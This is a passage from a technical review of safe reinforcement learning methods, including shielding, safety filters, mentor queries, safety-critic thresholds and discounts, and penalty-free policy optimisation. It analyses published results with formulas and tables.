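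*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies this idea to systems with unknown physics. The designer supplies a linear backup controller and a region in which that controller always keeps the system, even with bounded disturbances. The program learns the physics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction.

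Before each action, the program predicts the result of that action followed by up to N steps of the backup controller. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids, each of which should contain the real state with high probability. If every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the region, the program executes the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. This is safe because the check at the previous step verified a route back from the current state.

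The guarantee comes from adding up the chance of error at each check. If each check has an error probability of 0.0001, the total over 1,000 steps is at most 0.1, so an agent that starts inside the region stays safe with probability at least 0.9. This requires reliable margins of error and predictions that roughly follow a normal distribution.

Early in training, the margins were unreliable and some violations occurred. By the end, Goodall's method had no violations on any of ten simulated tasks, but it sometimes gave up a lot of performance. On a task that rewarded a cart for moving at a set speed while balancing a pole, it earned 30.7, compared with 152 for constrained policy optimization, which was safe 98% of the time. On a simulated hopping robot, the backup controller intervened at every step, and the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but nothing for moving forwards.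 Goodall attributes this to the limited backup controller and the small region where safety could be verified.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) enlarges the set of recoverable states by learning the backup policy. In training, this policy earns β^N if it reaches the certified region after N steps without a violation, where β is a discount between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. It therefore learns to arrive safely and, where possible, quickly.

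The backup policy needs no certificate because the program simulates it from the current state and counts that state as recoverable only if the policy reaches the region within a time limit. A poor backup policy makes the set of recoverable states smaller, but not less safe. The last layer of the task policy's network then changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the system in this set. Every state in the set has at least one permitted action, the one the backup policy would choose.

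An agent that starts in the set is guaranteed never to break its limits, with no probability of error. The method requires known, deterministic physics because the simulation has to match reality. The guarantee also assumes a sufficiently fast control rate.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. With either backup policy, the quadrotor stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test flights, but the learned one reduced the position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres.

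Yun and colleagues also removed the last layer after training, and the quadrotor broke the limit in every flight because the task policy had learned to rely on the correction. When they added the layer only after training, every flight was safe, but the tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger.

### A filter that allows every safe action

A filter that keeps an agent safe can also make it worse at its task. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. They assume a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could take the agent out of the viability kernel and leaves all other actions unchanged. Training must also start inside the kernel.

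Under these assumptions, the agent never fails, even during training. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. The best policy it can learn gets as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and the agent can therefore do anything a safe policy can. Proposing an unsafe action gives no advantage, since the filter replaces it with a safe one. FAITH's optimality result for viable states applies this theorem directly.

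The premise assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved, since a perfect filter must in effect mark the exact boundary of the viability kernel. It also requires that the kernel is not empty, which rules out the ice sheet. If a filter prevents failure but also blocks some safe actions, the agent learns only the best behaviour that the filter permits. Yun and colleagues prove this more limited optimality for their method.

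Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on two simulated car tasks. One used a learned reachability value to evaluate each action. Some violations still occurred, but fewer than with constrained policy optimization or unfiltered soft actor-critic. The other filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. No violations occurred with this filter in any of the five runs on each task. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.

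### Asking a mentor for help

A designer who cannot build a filter or a backup controller may still be able to provide a mentor who knows what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask such a mentor a limited number of questions. They score each decision by its chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these chances to get the overall chance.

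They show that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for standard methods to learn and the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's over a long enough period, while the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

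The mentor must know a safe action and, like any human supervisor, needs a warning that comes early enough to act on.

### The premises side by side

| Approach | Premise | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure horizon (SMBPO) | Every doomed state leads to failure within H steps | With a large enough penalty, the best policy avoids doomed states | The designer must know H, and the penalty grows exponentially with it |
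| Gaussian-process shielding | A backup controller keeps the system inside a certified region | The agent stays safe with a chosen probability once the model's error margins are reliable | Violations can occur early in training, and a small region leaves the agent little freedom |
| Safe arrival | A controller keeps the system inside a certified base region, and the physics is known and deterministic | No violations from any state where the simulated backup policy reaches the region in time | The model must match reality |
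| Perfect safety filter | A filter blocks exactly the actions that could leave the viability kernel | No violations, and as much long-run reward as the best safe policy | Someone must first build the filter |
| Asking for help | A mentor knows safe actions and answers in time | The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's | The mentor must be available, and the agent must be able to learn the mentor's behaviour |

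Several of these premises fail for a robot that starts on a dry floor and slides onto the ice with probability 0.05. Its starting state is outside the viability kernel, so the guarantee for a perfect filter does not apply. Safe arrival does not apply either, because the physics is random. Gaussian-process shielding would permit the first step only with an error tolerance of at least 0.05, 500 times the value Goodall used for the hopping robot. There is also no fixed horizon H on the ice, because the robot may stay upright for any number of steps before it falls. A mentor could not prevent the fall, but might know how to make it less damaging. A program could learn to do the same only if its measure of harm distinguished a hard fall from a soft one.

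## What the risk threshold and the discount mean

A recovery policy, like a human mentor, can help only if the warning comes in time. With a safety critic, the timing depends on the risk threshold ε and the safety discount γ, which SQRL sets by default to 0.1 and 0.7. An ε of 0.1 allows the robot to fail far more than 10% of the time.

### Why ε is not a tolerated failure rate

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.2 as a maximum failure probability. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the critic's value equals the probability of failure only if γ = 1. With a smaller γ, the value can be much lower than that probability.

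Suppose a robot fails with probability p at every step, whatever it does, and is otherwise in the same position as before. The robot on the ice was an example, with p = 0.2. The critic has a single value Q to learn, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q = γ · (p + (1 − p) · Q)

Solving for Q gives

Q = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

and solving for p gives

p = Q(1 − γ) / (γ(1 − Q))

With γ = 0.7 and Q = 0.1, p is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 0.048. A robot with this risk at each step is exactly at SQRL's default threshold, but its chance of surviving 100 steps is only about 0.8%. Episodes for SQRL's quadruped lasted up to 500 steps.

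The same threshold is stricter when γ is larger. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a 71% chance of failure over 100 steps at γ = 0.9, and an 11% chance at γ = 0.99.

The critic's discounted value is exactly the probability of failing before the episode ends, if the episode continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise stops. A failure k steps ahead happens only if the episode lasts that long, which has probability γ^k, the same weight the critic gives it. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) likewise states that a discounted safety value is exactly the probability of staying safe over a horizon of this random length. The horizon averages 1/(1 − γ) steps, as Eisele and colleagues note for their own filter. With γ = 0.7, SQRL's threshold therefore limits the risk of failure over a period that averages about 3.3 steps.

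SQRL's theorem does not cover the robot with the 4.8% risk. The theorem's second assumption requires the probability of immediate failure to be either zero or greater than ε, and 0.048 is between zero and ε. The assumption therefore excludes the small risks that add up over a long episode.

The threshold is also a poor predictor of how often a robot will fail. SQRL's quadruped fell about 5% of the time while learning its faster gait. If that means 5% of 500-step episodes, the average risk was about 0.0001 per step. A constant risk of that size would give a critic value of about 0.0002, or 1/400 of the threshold. Real falls come from a few dangerous moments rather than constant risk, but a designer still could not have calculated the 5% failure rate from the threshold.

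Setting γ to 1 would restore the plain meaning of ε but make the critic much less useful. The formula then gives Q = 1 for every p above zero, so a risk of one in a million per step gets the same value as a risk of one in five. The Bellman equation also no longer determines the value in some safe states. For a robot that stands still in a safe room forever, it reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies.

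### How early the alarm comes

Now suppose that failure is certain under the current policy and only its timing varies. If the robot will fail in exactly k steps, an exact critic has the value γ^k. The alarm is raised when γ^k is greater than ε, which means

k < ln ε / ln γ

With SQRL's defaults, the right-hand side is 6.46. The value is 0.118 six steps before the failure and 0.082 seven steps before it, so the alarm comes six steps ahead.

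The quantity γ^k also appears in control theory. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the constraint decay function and notes its similarity to the safety critic. The function describes deterministic systems, while the critic estimates a probability in random ones. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) interprets the function's value as the urgency of a violation.

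*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2023) shows that this function is zero only in states from which the policy never fails. Any positive threshold therefore allows actions that lead to certain failure if the failure is far enough away. This does no harm if the function's value exceeds the threshold while recovery is still possible.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and ε separately for each task in Recovery RL. The last two columns of the table show the values the two formulas give for their settings. The first is the number of steps before an inevitable failure at which an exact critic's estimate would reach the threshold. The second is the constant risk per step that would put the critic's estimate at the threshold.

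| Task | Recovery policy | γ | ε | Warning (steps) | Constant risk at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Both versions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 | 10.7% |
| Navigation 2 | Both versions | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 | 13.5% |
| Maze | Both versions | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 | 17.6% |
| Maze, from camera images | Model-free | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 | 6.0% |
| Maze, from camera images | Model-based | 0.60 | 0.05 | 5 | 3.5% |
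| Lifting a block | Model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 11.1% |
| Lifting a block | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 | 9.5% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | Model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 | 9.5% |
| Lifting a block near a moving obstacle | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 | 5.9% |
| da Vinci robot, from camera images | Model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 | 4.3% |

(The paper prints one threshold, for the model-free policy in the camera-image maze, as "0, 1". This is evidently a misprint for 0.1, the value it lists for other methods on that task.)

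The threshold alone is a poor guide to how early the warning comes. It is six times as high in Navigation 1 as on the da Vinci robot, yet both settings give five steps of warning. In the two block-lifting tasks, the model-based recovery policy had two more steps of warning than the model-free one, which may be part of why it did better.

The formula also helps explain the failures on the da Vinci robot, all of which occurred without an alarm. One step before an inevitable collision, an exact critic would output 0.55, 11 times the threshold. Either the critic was wrong or the collisions were unlikely until they happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute the failures to the critic's quality.

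Thananjeyan and colleagues chose these settings to maximise the ratio of successes to failures, with 1 added to each count, so the settings do not represent failure rates that anyone had judged acceptable. By that measure, 200 successes with 8 failures score 22.3, while 20 successes with no failures score 21.

### How much warning a recovery needs

The braking car shows how to set the parameters from the length of a recovery. It travels at 20 m/s, takes ten steps a second and needs 25 steps to stop. If it starts to brake slightly too late, it brakes for almost 25 steps before hitting the wall. A critic that evaluates full braking must therefore rate the risk above ε when a crash is inevitable up to 25 steps ahead. With ε = 0.1, this requires γ^25 > 0.1, so γ must be greater than about 0.912.

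A critic that evaluates a driver who never brakes can use a lower discount γ. At a constant speed the car covers 2 metres per step, and it needs 25 metres to stop. The alarm must come 26 metres from the wall, 13 steps before the crash, which requires a γ of at least 0.84. With SQRL's default of 0.7, the alarm would come 12 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at about 14 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

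The right numbers therefore depend on how long the recovery takes, which policy the critic rates, and how often the computer makes decisions. If the same car made 100 decisions a second, stopping would take 250 steps, and the minimum γ for the critic that rates full braking would rise from 0.912 to 0.991.

Many pairs of γ and ε give the same amount of warning before an inevitable failure, but they treat constant risks very differently. The next table lists four pairs that give 25 steps of warning.

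| γ | ε | Constant risk per step at threshold | Chance of failure in 100 steps at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.00013 | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.9% | 58% |
| 0.95 | 0.277 | 2.0% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | 3.5% | 97% |

A neural network can hardly distinguish the top row's threshold, 0.00013, from zero, although the pair in that row looks safest. The bottom row's pair is easier to learn, but it allows a constant risk that makes failure almost certain over 100 steps. A designer who wants enough warning and a strict limit on constant risk needs a low γ, which requires a critic accurate enough to use a tiny threshold.

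### Uncertain failures and changing policies

Most failures are neither certain nor equally likely at every step. If a failure will happen k steps ahead with probability q, and otherwise never, the critic's value is q · γ^k. With SQRL's defaults, a 50% chance of failure raises the alarm four steps ahead, compared with six for a certain failure. A chance below about 14% never raises it, even at the last step.

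A single value can therefore describe very different situations. With γ = 0.7, a value of 0.1 could mean a certain failure between six and seven steps away, a 14% chance of failing at the next step and no danger afterwards, or a 4.8% risk at every step. Braking at once might prevent the certain failure, but a robot that faces the same risk at every step may have nowhere safer to go.

The critic's value sets a lower limit on the average time to failure. Eisele and colleagues prove such a bound for their filter, using a logarithm to base γ. The same reasoning applies to a safety critic, because the average of γ^T is never less than γ raised to the average T. The average time to failure is therefore at least ln Q / ln γ. For a value of 0.1 at γ = 0.7, this is 6.46 steps, while the robot with the 4.8% risk lasts 21 steps on average. The bound applies only to the average, so a failure could still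 come at the next step.

The timing of the alarm also changes as the policy learns. If the driver who never brakes learns to brake fully at 26 metres, the exact value there falls to zero, although the wall is as close as before. Recovery RL's critic evaluates the task and recovery policies together, so successful recoveries lower its values too. The alarm then tends to come later, closer to the point where recovery becomes impossible. A threshold and discount that gave enough warning early in training may not do so later.

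Changes in the environment have a similar effect. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) lowers the threshold when conditions are about to change faster than the learner can adapt. The program estimates current traffic conditions from recent driving, forecasts how they will change, and compares the forecast change with those the learner recovered from in calibration runs. If the forecast change is larger, the program lowers the threshold in proportion to the excess.

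Tomashevskiy tested this in a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, with abrupt changes in traffic density and in how aggressively other cars drove. The method reduced violations mainly in the short periods around each change. It measures risk from gaps between cars and times to collision instead of using a learned critic, so the experiment does not show how well the adjustment would work despite a critic's errors.

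Ascari and colleagues avoid a fixed discount by rating whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. In their critic's equation, the probability that the manoeuvre continues replaces γ. The critic then estimates the probability that the whole manoeuvre is safe, however long it lasts. The estimate excludes what happens afterwards, so a car could complete a safe manoeuvre and end up where every next manoeuvre is dangerous.

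### What sensitivity experiments found

Srinivasan and colleagues tested two thresholds on the navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, adding extra noise to the agent's movements. With ε = 0.05, the agent took the long way around the pits. With ε = 0.2, it crossed the bridge. These results were consistent over several trials, so the threshold controls how much risk the agent takes.

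However, they do not report how often the agent failed at each setting, so the test does not show that ε = 0.05 keeps failures below 5%. At the task's usual discount of 0.65, a constant risk of 2.8% per step would be exactly at the stricter threshold, yet 58% of 30-step episodes would end in failure.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested different thresholds on the block-lifting task, with ten runs for each setting. With γ held fixed, model-based Recovery RL had relatively few failures and kept succeeding at the task over a range of ε. The methods that rely on penalty weights were more sensitive to those weights.

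This result covers one task and gives more evidence about ε than about γ. The formula suggests that γ can matter more than ε. At the setting used for model-based recovery, the critic gives six steps of warning. Halving ε extends this to 10 steps, while raising γ from 0.85 to 0.95 extends it to 20.

Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the trained critic's values across their navigation tasks. As γ rose, the values increased more gradually near obstacles, which allowed earlier detection. But when γ was too high, high values spread so far that safe and unsafe states became difficult to distinguish.

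Both formulas help explain this. With γ = 0.7, an exact critic's value is 0.17 when a certain failure is 5 steps away and 0.03 when it is 10 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.95 and 0.90, so a small approximation error could reverse their order. A higher γ also increases the effect of background risk. A constant risk of 1% per step gives a value of 0.02 at γ = 0.7 but 0.50 at γ = 0.99. With the higher γ, a clumsy policy early in training could therefore make almost every state look dangerous.

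Recent studies differ on how much the exact numbers matter. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025), in *Bresa*, found that the discounts had a big influence. Their method resembles Recovery RL, but it checks the critic many times during each robot action and can interrupt the action. They compared it with a version that checks only once, before the action starts.

On a simulated navigation task, both versions used ε = 0.3, but the best γ was 0.65 for Bresa and 0.80 for the version with a single check. With these settings, the formula gives two steps of warning for Bresa and five for the single-check version. Bresa may need less warning because it can react in the middle of an action. The step counts are approximate because interrupted actions vary in length.

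Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani used γ = 0.675 and ε = 0.45 for a second task, in which a robot arm had to feel its way through a maze without exceeding a contact force of 30 newtons. These values again give about two steps of warning.

They also varied the safety discount on the navigation task, training each method 24 times per setting. Bresa had a better ratio of successes to violations than the other version across the values tested. Their discussion of this study gives 0.75 as the best safety discount, but the main experiment used 0.65 for Bresa, so the best value is unclear even on one task. They conclude that performance depends heavily on the discounts and the size of the actions, and that the best settings may vary by task and environment.

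Because warning is measured in steps, the distance it covers depends on the size of the actions. In the navigation task, an action moves the agent by up to 3 units, so five full steps cover 15 units. If the largest action were 1 unit, the same discount and threshold would give a warning only 5 units from an obstacle.

Shithil and Liu report much less sensitivity. They used γ = 0.99 for all three of their tasks and calibrated a risk threshold for each one:

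| Task | ε | Warning (steps) | Warning if ε is 20% higher or lower | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block from a stack | 0.44 | 81 | 63 to 103 | Less than 8% |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg | 0.61 | 49 | 31 to 71 | Less than 9% |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 0.65 | 42 | 24 to 65 | Less than 5% |

The warning times in the table come from the formula, and the success rates come from their experiments, in which they raised or lowered the risk and uncertainty thresholds together. On the USB task, the robot makes ten decisions a second, so its warning of 42 steps lasts about 4 seconds. Changing the threshold by 20% could shorten this to 2.4 seconds or lengthen it to 6.5, with little effect on success.

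That is good evidence that the robot can learn the task without a precisely chosen threshold. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Shithil and Liu report only the change in success rate, not the change in unsafe events. Their second alarm, which responds to the critic's uncertainty, may also have compensated for a poorly set risk threshold.

These results could all be explained by how long the warning lasts relative to the recovery. Losing one or two steps of warning matters little if the warning is much longer than the recovery, but can make the recovery fail if the warning lasts only a few steps. This explanation remains untested because none of these studies reports how many steps its recoveries took.

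### Why tuning can be unsafe

A designer usually discovers that a threshold is too high by watching the robot fail, so Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both the threshold and the discount during pre-training. To be 95% confident that a setting's failure rate is below 1%, a designer also needs about 300 episodes without a failure.

Such tests are practical in simulation. In the Bresa study, each discount value required 24 training runs of 120 episodes per method, or 2,880 episodes. The tests are harder to run on a physical robot. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three sessions of three hours, so testing five thresholds for one method in the same way would take 45 hours, and the robot would have to train with any poorly chosen thresholds among them.

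Tuning during pre-training avoids this, but the real task may require more warning. Suppose a designer tunes the car's critic at 15 m/s, using a driver who never brakes, and chooses γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1. The alarm then comes 10 steps before a crash, when the car is 15 metres from the wall and needs 14 metres to stop. At 20 m/s, the alarm still comes 10 steps before a crash, but the car is 20 metres from the wall and needs 25 metres to stop.

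The speed of SQRL's quadruped rose by the same proportion, from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second. The robot still fell much less often with the critic than without one, so the settings transferred well enough to be useful. Srinivasan and colleagues did not report whether different settings would have worked better at the higher speed.

Shithil and Liu instead calibrated their thresholds on 50 successful and 50 failed recorded runs for each task. They chose the pair of thresholds that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones, excluding pairs that would accept or reject almost everything. They kept these thresholds fixed while training on the robot. This avoids testing bad thresholds on the robot, but it requires 50 failures for every new task. A threshold that separates recorded successes from failures can also still raise the alarm too late for the robot to recover, which this calibration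 does not directly test.

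## Other hand-set quantities and attempts to remove them

The risk threshold and the safety discount set the timing of the alarm. Most systems also need other quantities that a designer has to supply for each problem:

| Quantity | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | Sets how much predicted risk counts against reward in training | Thananjeyan and colleagues used weights from 10 to 5,000 for one of the methods they compared with Recovery RL |
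| Degree of overestimation | Raises the critic's risk estimates to make the agent more cautious | Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 5 |
| Scale of the safety margin | Sets how much distance from failure counts compared with reward | A car's margin may be in metres and its reward in points |
| Size of a designed safe region | Sets how far a robot can stray before a recovery starts | On Ant, a smaller radius for SafeExplorer led to fewer falls but less reward |
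| Examples of failure | Show the critic what it has to predict | Recovery RL needed recorded failures before it started the block-lifting task |

Researchers have tried to remove or automate many of these choices, along with the threshold and the discount. Some of their methods only replace this tuning with tuning another number or collecting data. Few have been shown to work on several very different problems with the same setting.

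### Penalty weights

A penalty weight converts risk into units of reward, so the right value depends on how the designer measures both. If the designer measures a robot's progress in centimetres instead of metres, every reward becomes 100 times as large, and the penalty weight must rise by the same factor to produce the same behaviour. Such differences may partly explain the range from 10 to 5,000.

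Many algorithms, including SQRL, adjust the weight during training. Such a weight is a Lagrange multiplier, and it usually rises when a cost, such as the number of safety violations, is above a limit and falls when the cost is below it. The designer still chooses the limit, the starting weight and the speed of adjustment.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that when the limit is zero, as it should be if any violation is a catastrophe, this approach can raise the weight but never lower it, because costs cannot be negative. A weight that starts too low can permit unsafe behaviour, and one that is too high can keep the policy overcautious for the rest of training.

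Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) replaces the weight with a fixed fraction called the safety bias. Like TRPO, it limits how much each training update can change the policy. Within that limit, it computes one update that raises the reward as much as possible and another that lowers the cost as much as possible. It then blends the two, using as much of the reward update as it can while still achieving the fraction of the largest possible cost reduction set by the safety bias.

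Suppose the reward update would raise the cost by 1 and the cost update would lower it by 4. With a safety bias of 0.75, the blend has to lower the cost by 3. The program therefore uses 20% of the reward update and 80% of the cost update, since 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.

Unlike a penalty weight, the safety bias has no units. If every cost were ten times as large, the two updates would change the cost by +10 and −40, the required reduction would be 30, and the blend would be the same. Rescaling the reward makes no difference either, because the limit on policy change fixes the size of the reward update. This makes it more plausible that one value could suit many tasks.

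With a bias of 1, an update must always reduce cost as much as possible, as constrained policy optimization (CPO) does when its policy breaks the limit. Wagner and colleagues give an example of how this can trap an agent. The agent earns a reward by entering a second state, where one action is safe and another is unsafe. CPO's updates never make the agent more likely to enter that state, because entering it is risky as long as the policy might choose the unsafe action there. If the agent enters half the time at first, it can never earn more than half the available reward. With a bias below 1, an update can use part of the permitted change to make the unsafe action less likely.

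They also prove that, in a finite problem with exact calculations, any bias between 0 and 1 eventually leads to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. In theory, the bias therefore affects only the route to the best policy, but in practice it also affects the result because training stops early and the calculations are approximate.

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated safety problems. They compared it with CPO and with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which add a Lagrange multiplier to two standard algorithms. Both Lagrangian methods started the multiplier at 0.001 and adjusted it at the same rate on every task. Each table entry gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward, counting episodes with a violation as zero.

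| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 81%, 11 | 99%, 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 59%, −0.29 | 78%, −0.49 | 77%, −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 65%, −0.13 | 89%, −0.19 | 93%, −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 45%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.23 | 82%, −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 58%, 510 | 60%, 72 | 100%, 880 |
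| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 57%, 18 | 33%, 1.3 | 99%, −3.8 |

With identical settings, TRPO-Lagrangian was safe in 89% of episodes on one task and 33% on another. Its results also varied between runs on Hopper Velocity, where the standard deviation was 50 percentage points around an average of 60%. Some of those runs must have ended with an almost always safe policy and others with an almost always unsafe one. This fits the explanation that multipliers are unreliable when the limit is zero. But the comparison used only one starting weight and one speed of adjustment, so it does not show how much either affected the results.

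SB-TRPO used a bias of 0.75 on all seven tasks, whose rewards differ by a factor of more than a thousand. This is good evidence that the setting transfers between tasks, although Wagner and colleagues chose it after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9. In that range, a higher bias gave more safety and less reward, so the designer still has to decide how to balance the two. The best value also depends on the rest of the algorithm. With a different method of estimating which actions are better than average, a bias of 0.8 gave about the same results as 0.75 did in the main version.

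The cost limit can become another tuning parameter. When Wagner and colleagues raised it from 0 to 15 for the other methods, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

SB-TRPO does not replace a safety filter. It was designed to make the final policy safe, and it assumes that violations during training do no harm. The main version has no critic and blocks no actions. About a third of its episodes on Car Goal contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when the policy is in use.

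### A threshold computed from recent failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the risk threshold automatically with the formula ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − V). The designer chooses χ, the permitted probability of failure in an episode, which is easier to judge than a discounted critic value. V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. The threshold is negative whenever V exceeds χ, and zero in the first round because the program initially sets V equal to χ.

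The threshold is very strict even when there are no failures. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, both used in the experiments, it is at most 0.0003. An exact critic's estimate would exceed this about 800 steps before an inevitable failure, and the episodes lasted only 500 steps. If the risk stayed at this threshold, about 0.15% of episodes would end in failure, one-twentieth of the permitted 3%.

The threshold is so strict because the formula was derived for an action's advantage, which is its risk minus the policy's average risk in the same state. A new policy's failure rate is roughly V + A/(1 − γ), where A is the average advantage of its actions. For the failure rate to stay below χ, A has to be below (1 − γ)(χ − V). But the program applies this limit to each action's total risk. If the policy's average risk in some state is 0.02 and an action's total risk is 0.01, the action's advantage is −0.01,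 which is well within the limit, but its total risk is more than 30 times the threshold.

The strictness may matter little in practice, since the program always executes the lowest-risk candidate. The limit χ also determines how a Lagrange multiplier rises and falls during training. This may be the main reason stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning in the experiments.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each update:

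χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · A / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in V, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average advantage, and δ limits how much an update can change the policy. A is the largest magnitude that the new policy's average advantage reaches in any state. Nobody can calculate A before the update, so the paper uses an upper limit of 2.

With the paper's values of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is then about 2,800. Since a probability never exceeds 1, the bound is meaningful only if the overestimate cancels this term. This requires Δ to exceed 28, but a critic whose values lie between 0 and 1 cannot overestimate an advantage by more than 2. The true A may be far smaller than its upper limit, but it would have to be about 0.00007 to bring the last term down to 0.1. The bound therefore gives no practical guarantee at the settings used in the experiments.

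The experimental results were more encouraging. The experiments covered five varied simulated tasks: a point robot and a car avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block in two settings, and a quadruped learning to walk. The method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with the same γ on all five tasks. However, some of the tasks were easier because of how they were set up. In the trap tasks, the agent failed only after a total of 25 steps inside traps, which left time to escape. In the walking task, the quadruped started with a controller that could already keep it standing.

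With χ = 0, the agents still failed many times early in training because the critic was inaccurate. The designer can choose χ instead of tuning ε, but cannot expect the failure rate early in training to match χ.

### How much to overestimate risk

Bharadhwaj and colleagues train their critic to overestimate risk, and a weight sets how strongly training pushes the estimates upwards. They used a weight of 0.5 on all their tasks and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5. If that holds more widely, designers hardly need to tune this weight.

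However, overestimation can interfere with policy training even when the agent fails less often. Training uses the critic's slope to determine how to change an action to reduce its risk, and that slope becomes flat or misleading if the critic rates nearly everything as dangerous. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which overestimates most where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high.

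USC computes an uncertainty score u for each recorded action, which is higher when that action would have a larger effect on the critic's parameters. The weight on overestimation is log(1 + u), and it doubles if the predicted cost is above the average for the current batch. A familiar, low-cost action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while an unfamiliar, high-cost action with u = 10 gets about 4.8.

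After each update, the program also selects the examples with the highest critic uncertainty and moves their predicted costs towards those of similar examples with lower uncertainty. Without this step, costs were higher on all six test tasks.

Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' predictions with the true costs on CarGoal2, a simulated driving task. The mean squared error of the slope was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 0.10 for USC. The conservative critic was better than USC at separating safe from unsafe states, with a contrast error of 0.04 compared with 0.08, but its inaccurate slope made it a poor guide for the policy on how to avoid the unsafe ones.

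The next table compares average reward and cost per episode for the two methods.

| Task | Cost limit | Reward, conservative critic | Reward, USC | Cost, conservative critic | Cost, USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.56 | 6.55 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.65 | 8.84 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.48 | 6.38 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 6.45 | 7.69 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
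| FetchReach | 5.0 | −1.53 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 4.13 | 3.76 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

USC had a lower cost on five tasks and a higher reward on four, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. On CarGoal2, for example, the costs differ by 0.23 and have standard deviations of 1.27 and 1.44. The abstract's figure of about 40% fewer violations seems to come from CarButton1 and compares USC with an agent that has no safety mechanism. On that task, the conservative critic had a lower cost than USC.

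USC's average cost exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks. The designer still had to set a limit for each task, and these ranged from 0.1 to 5. USC automates the decision about where to be cautious, but it adds other settings, such as the number of uncertain examples to correct after each update.

### Calibrating thresholds on recorded runs

SEVI, the method of Shithil and Liu, has one threshold for predicted risk and another for the critic's uncertainty. Calibration on 50 successful and 50 failed runs gave a different pair for each task:

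| Task | Risk threshold | Uncertainty threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block from a stack | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Fitting a nut onto a peg | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 0.65 | 0.45 |

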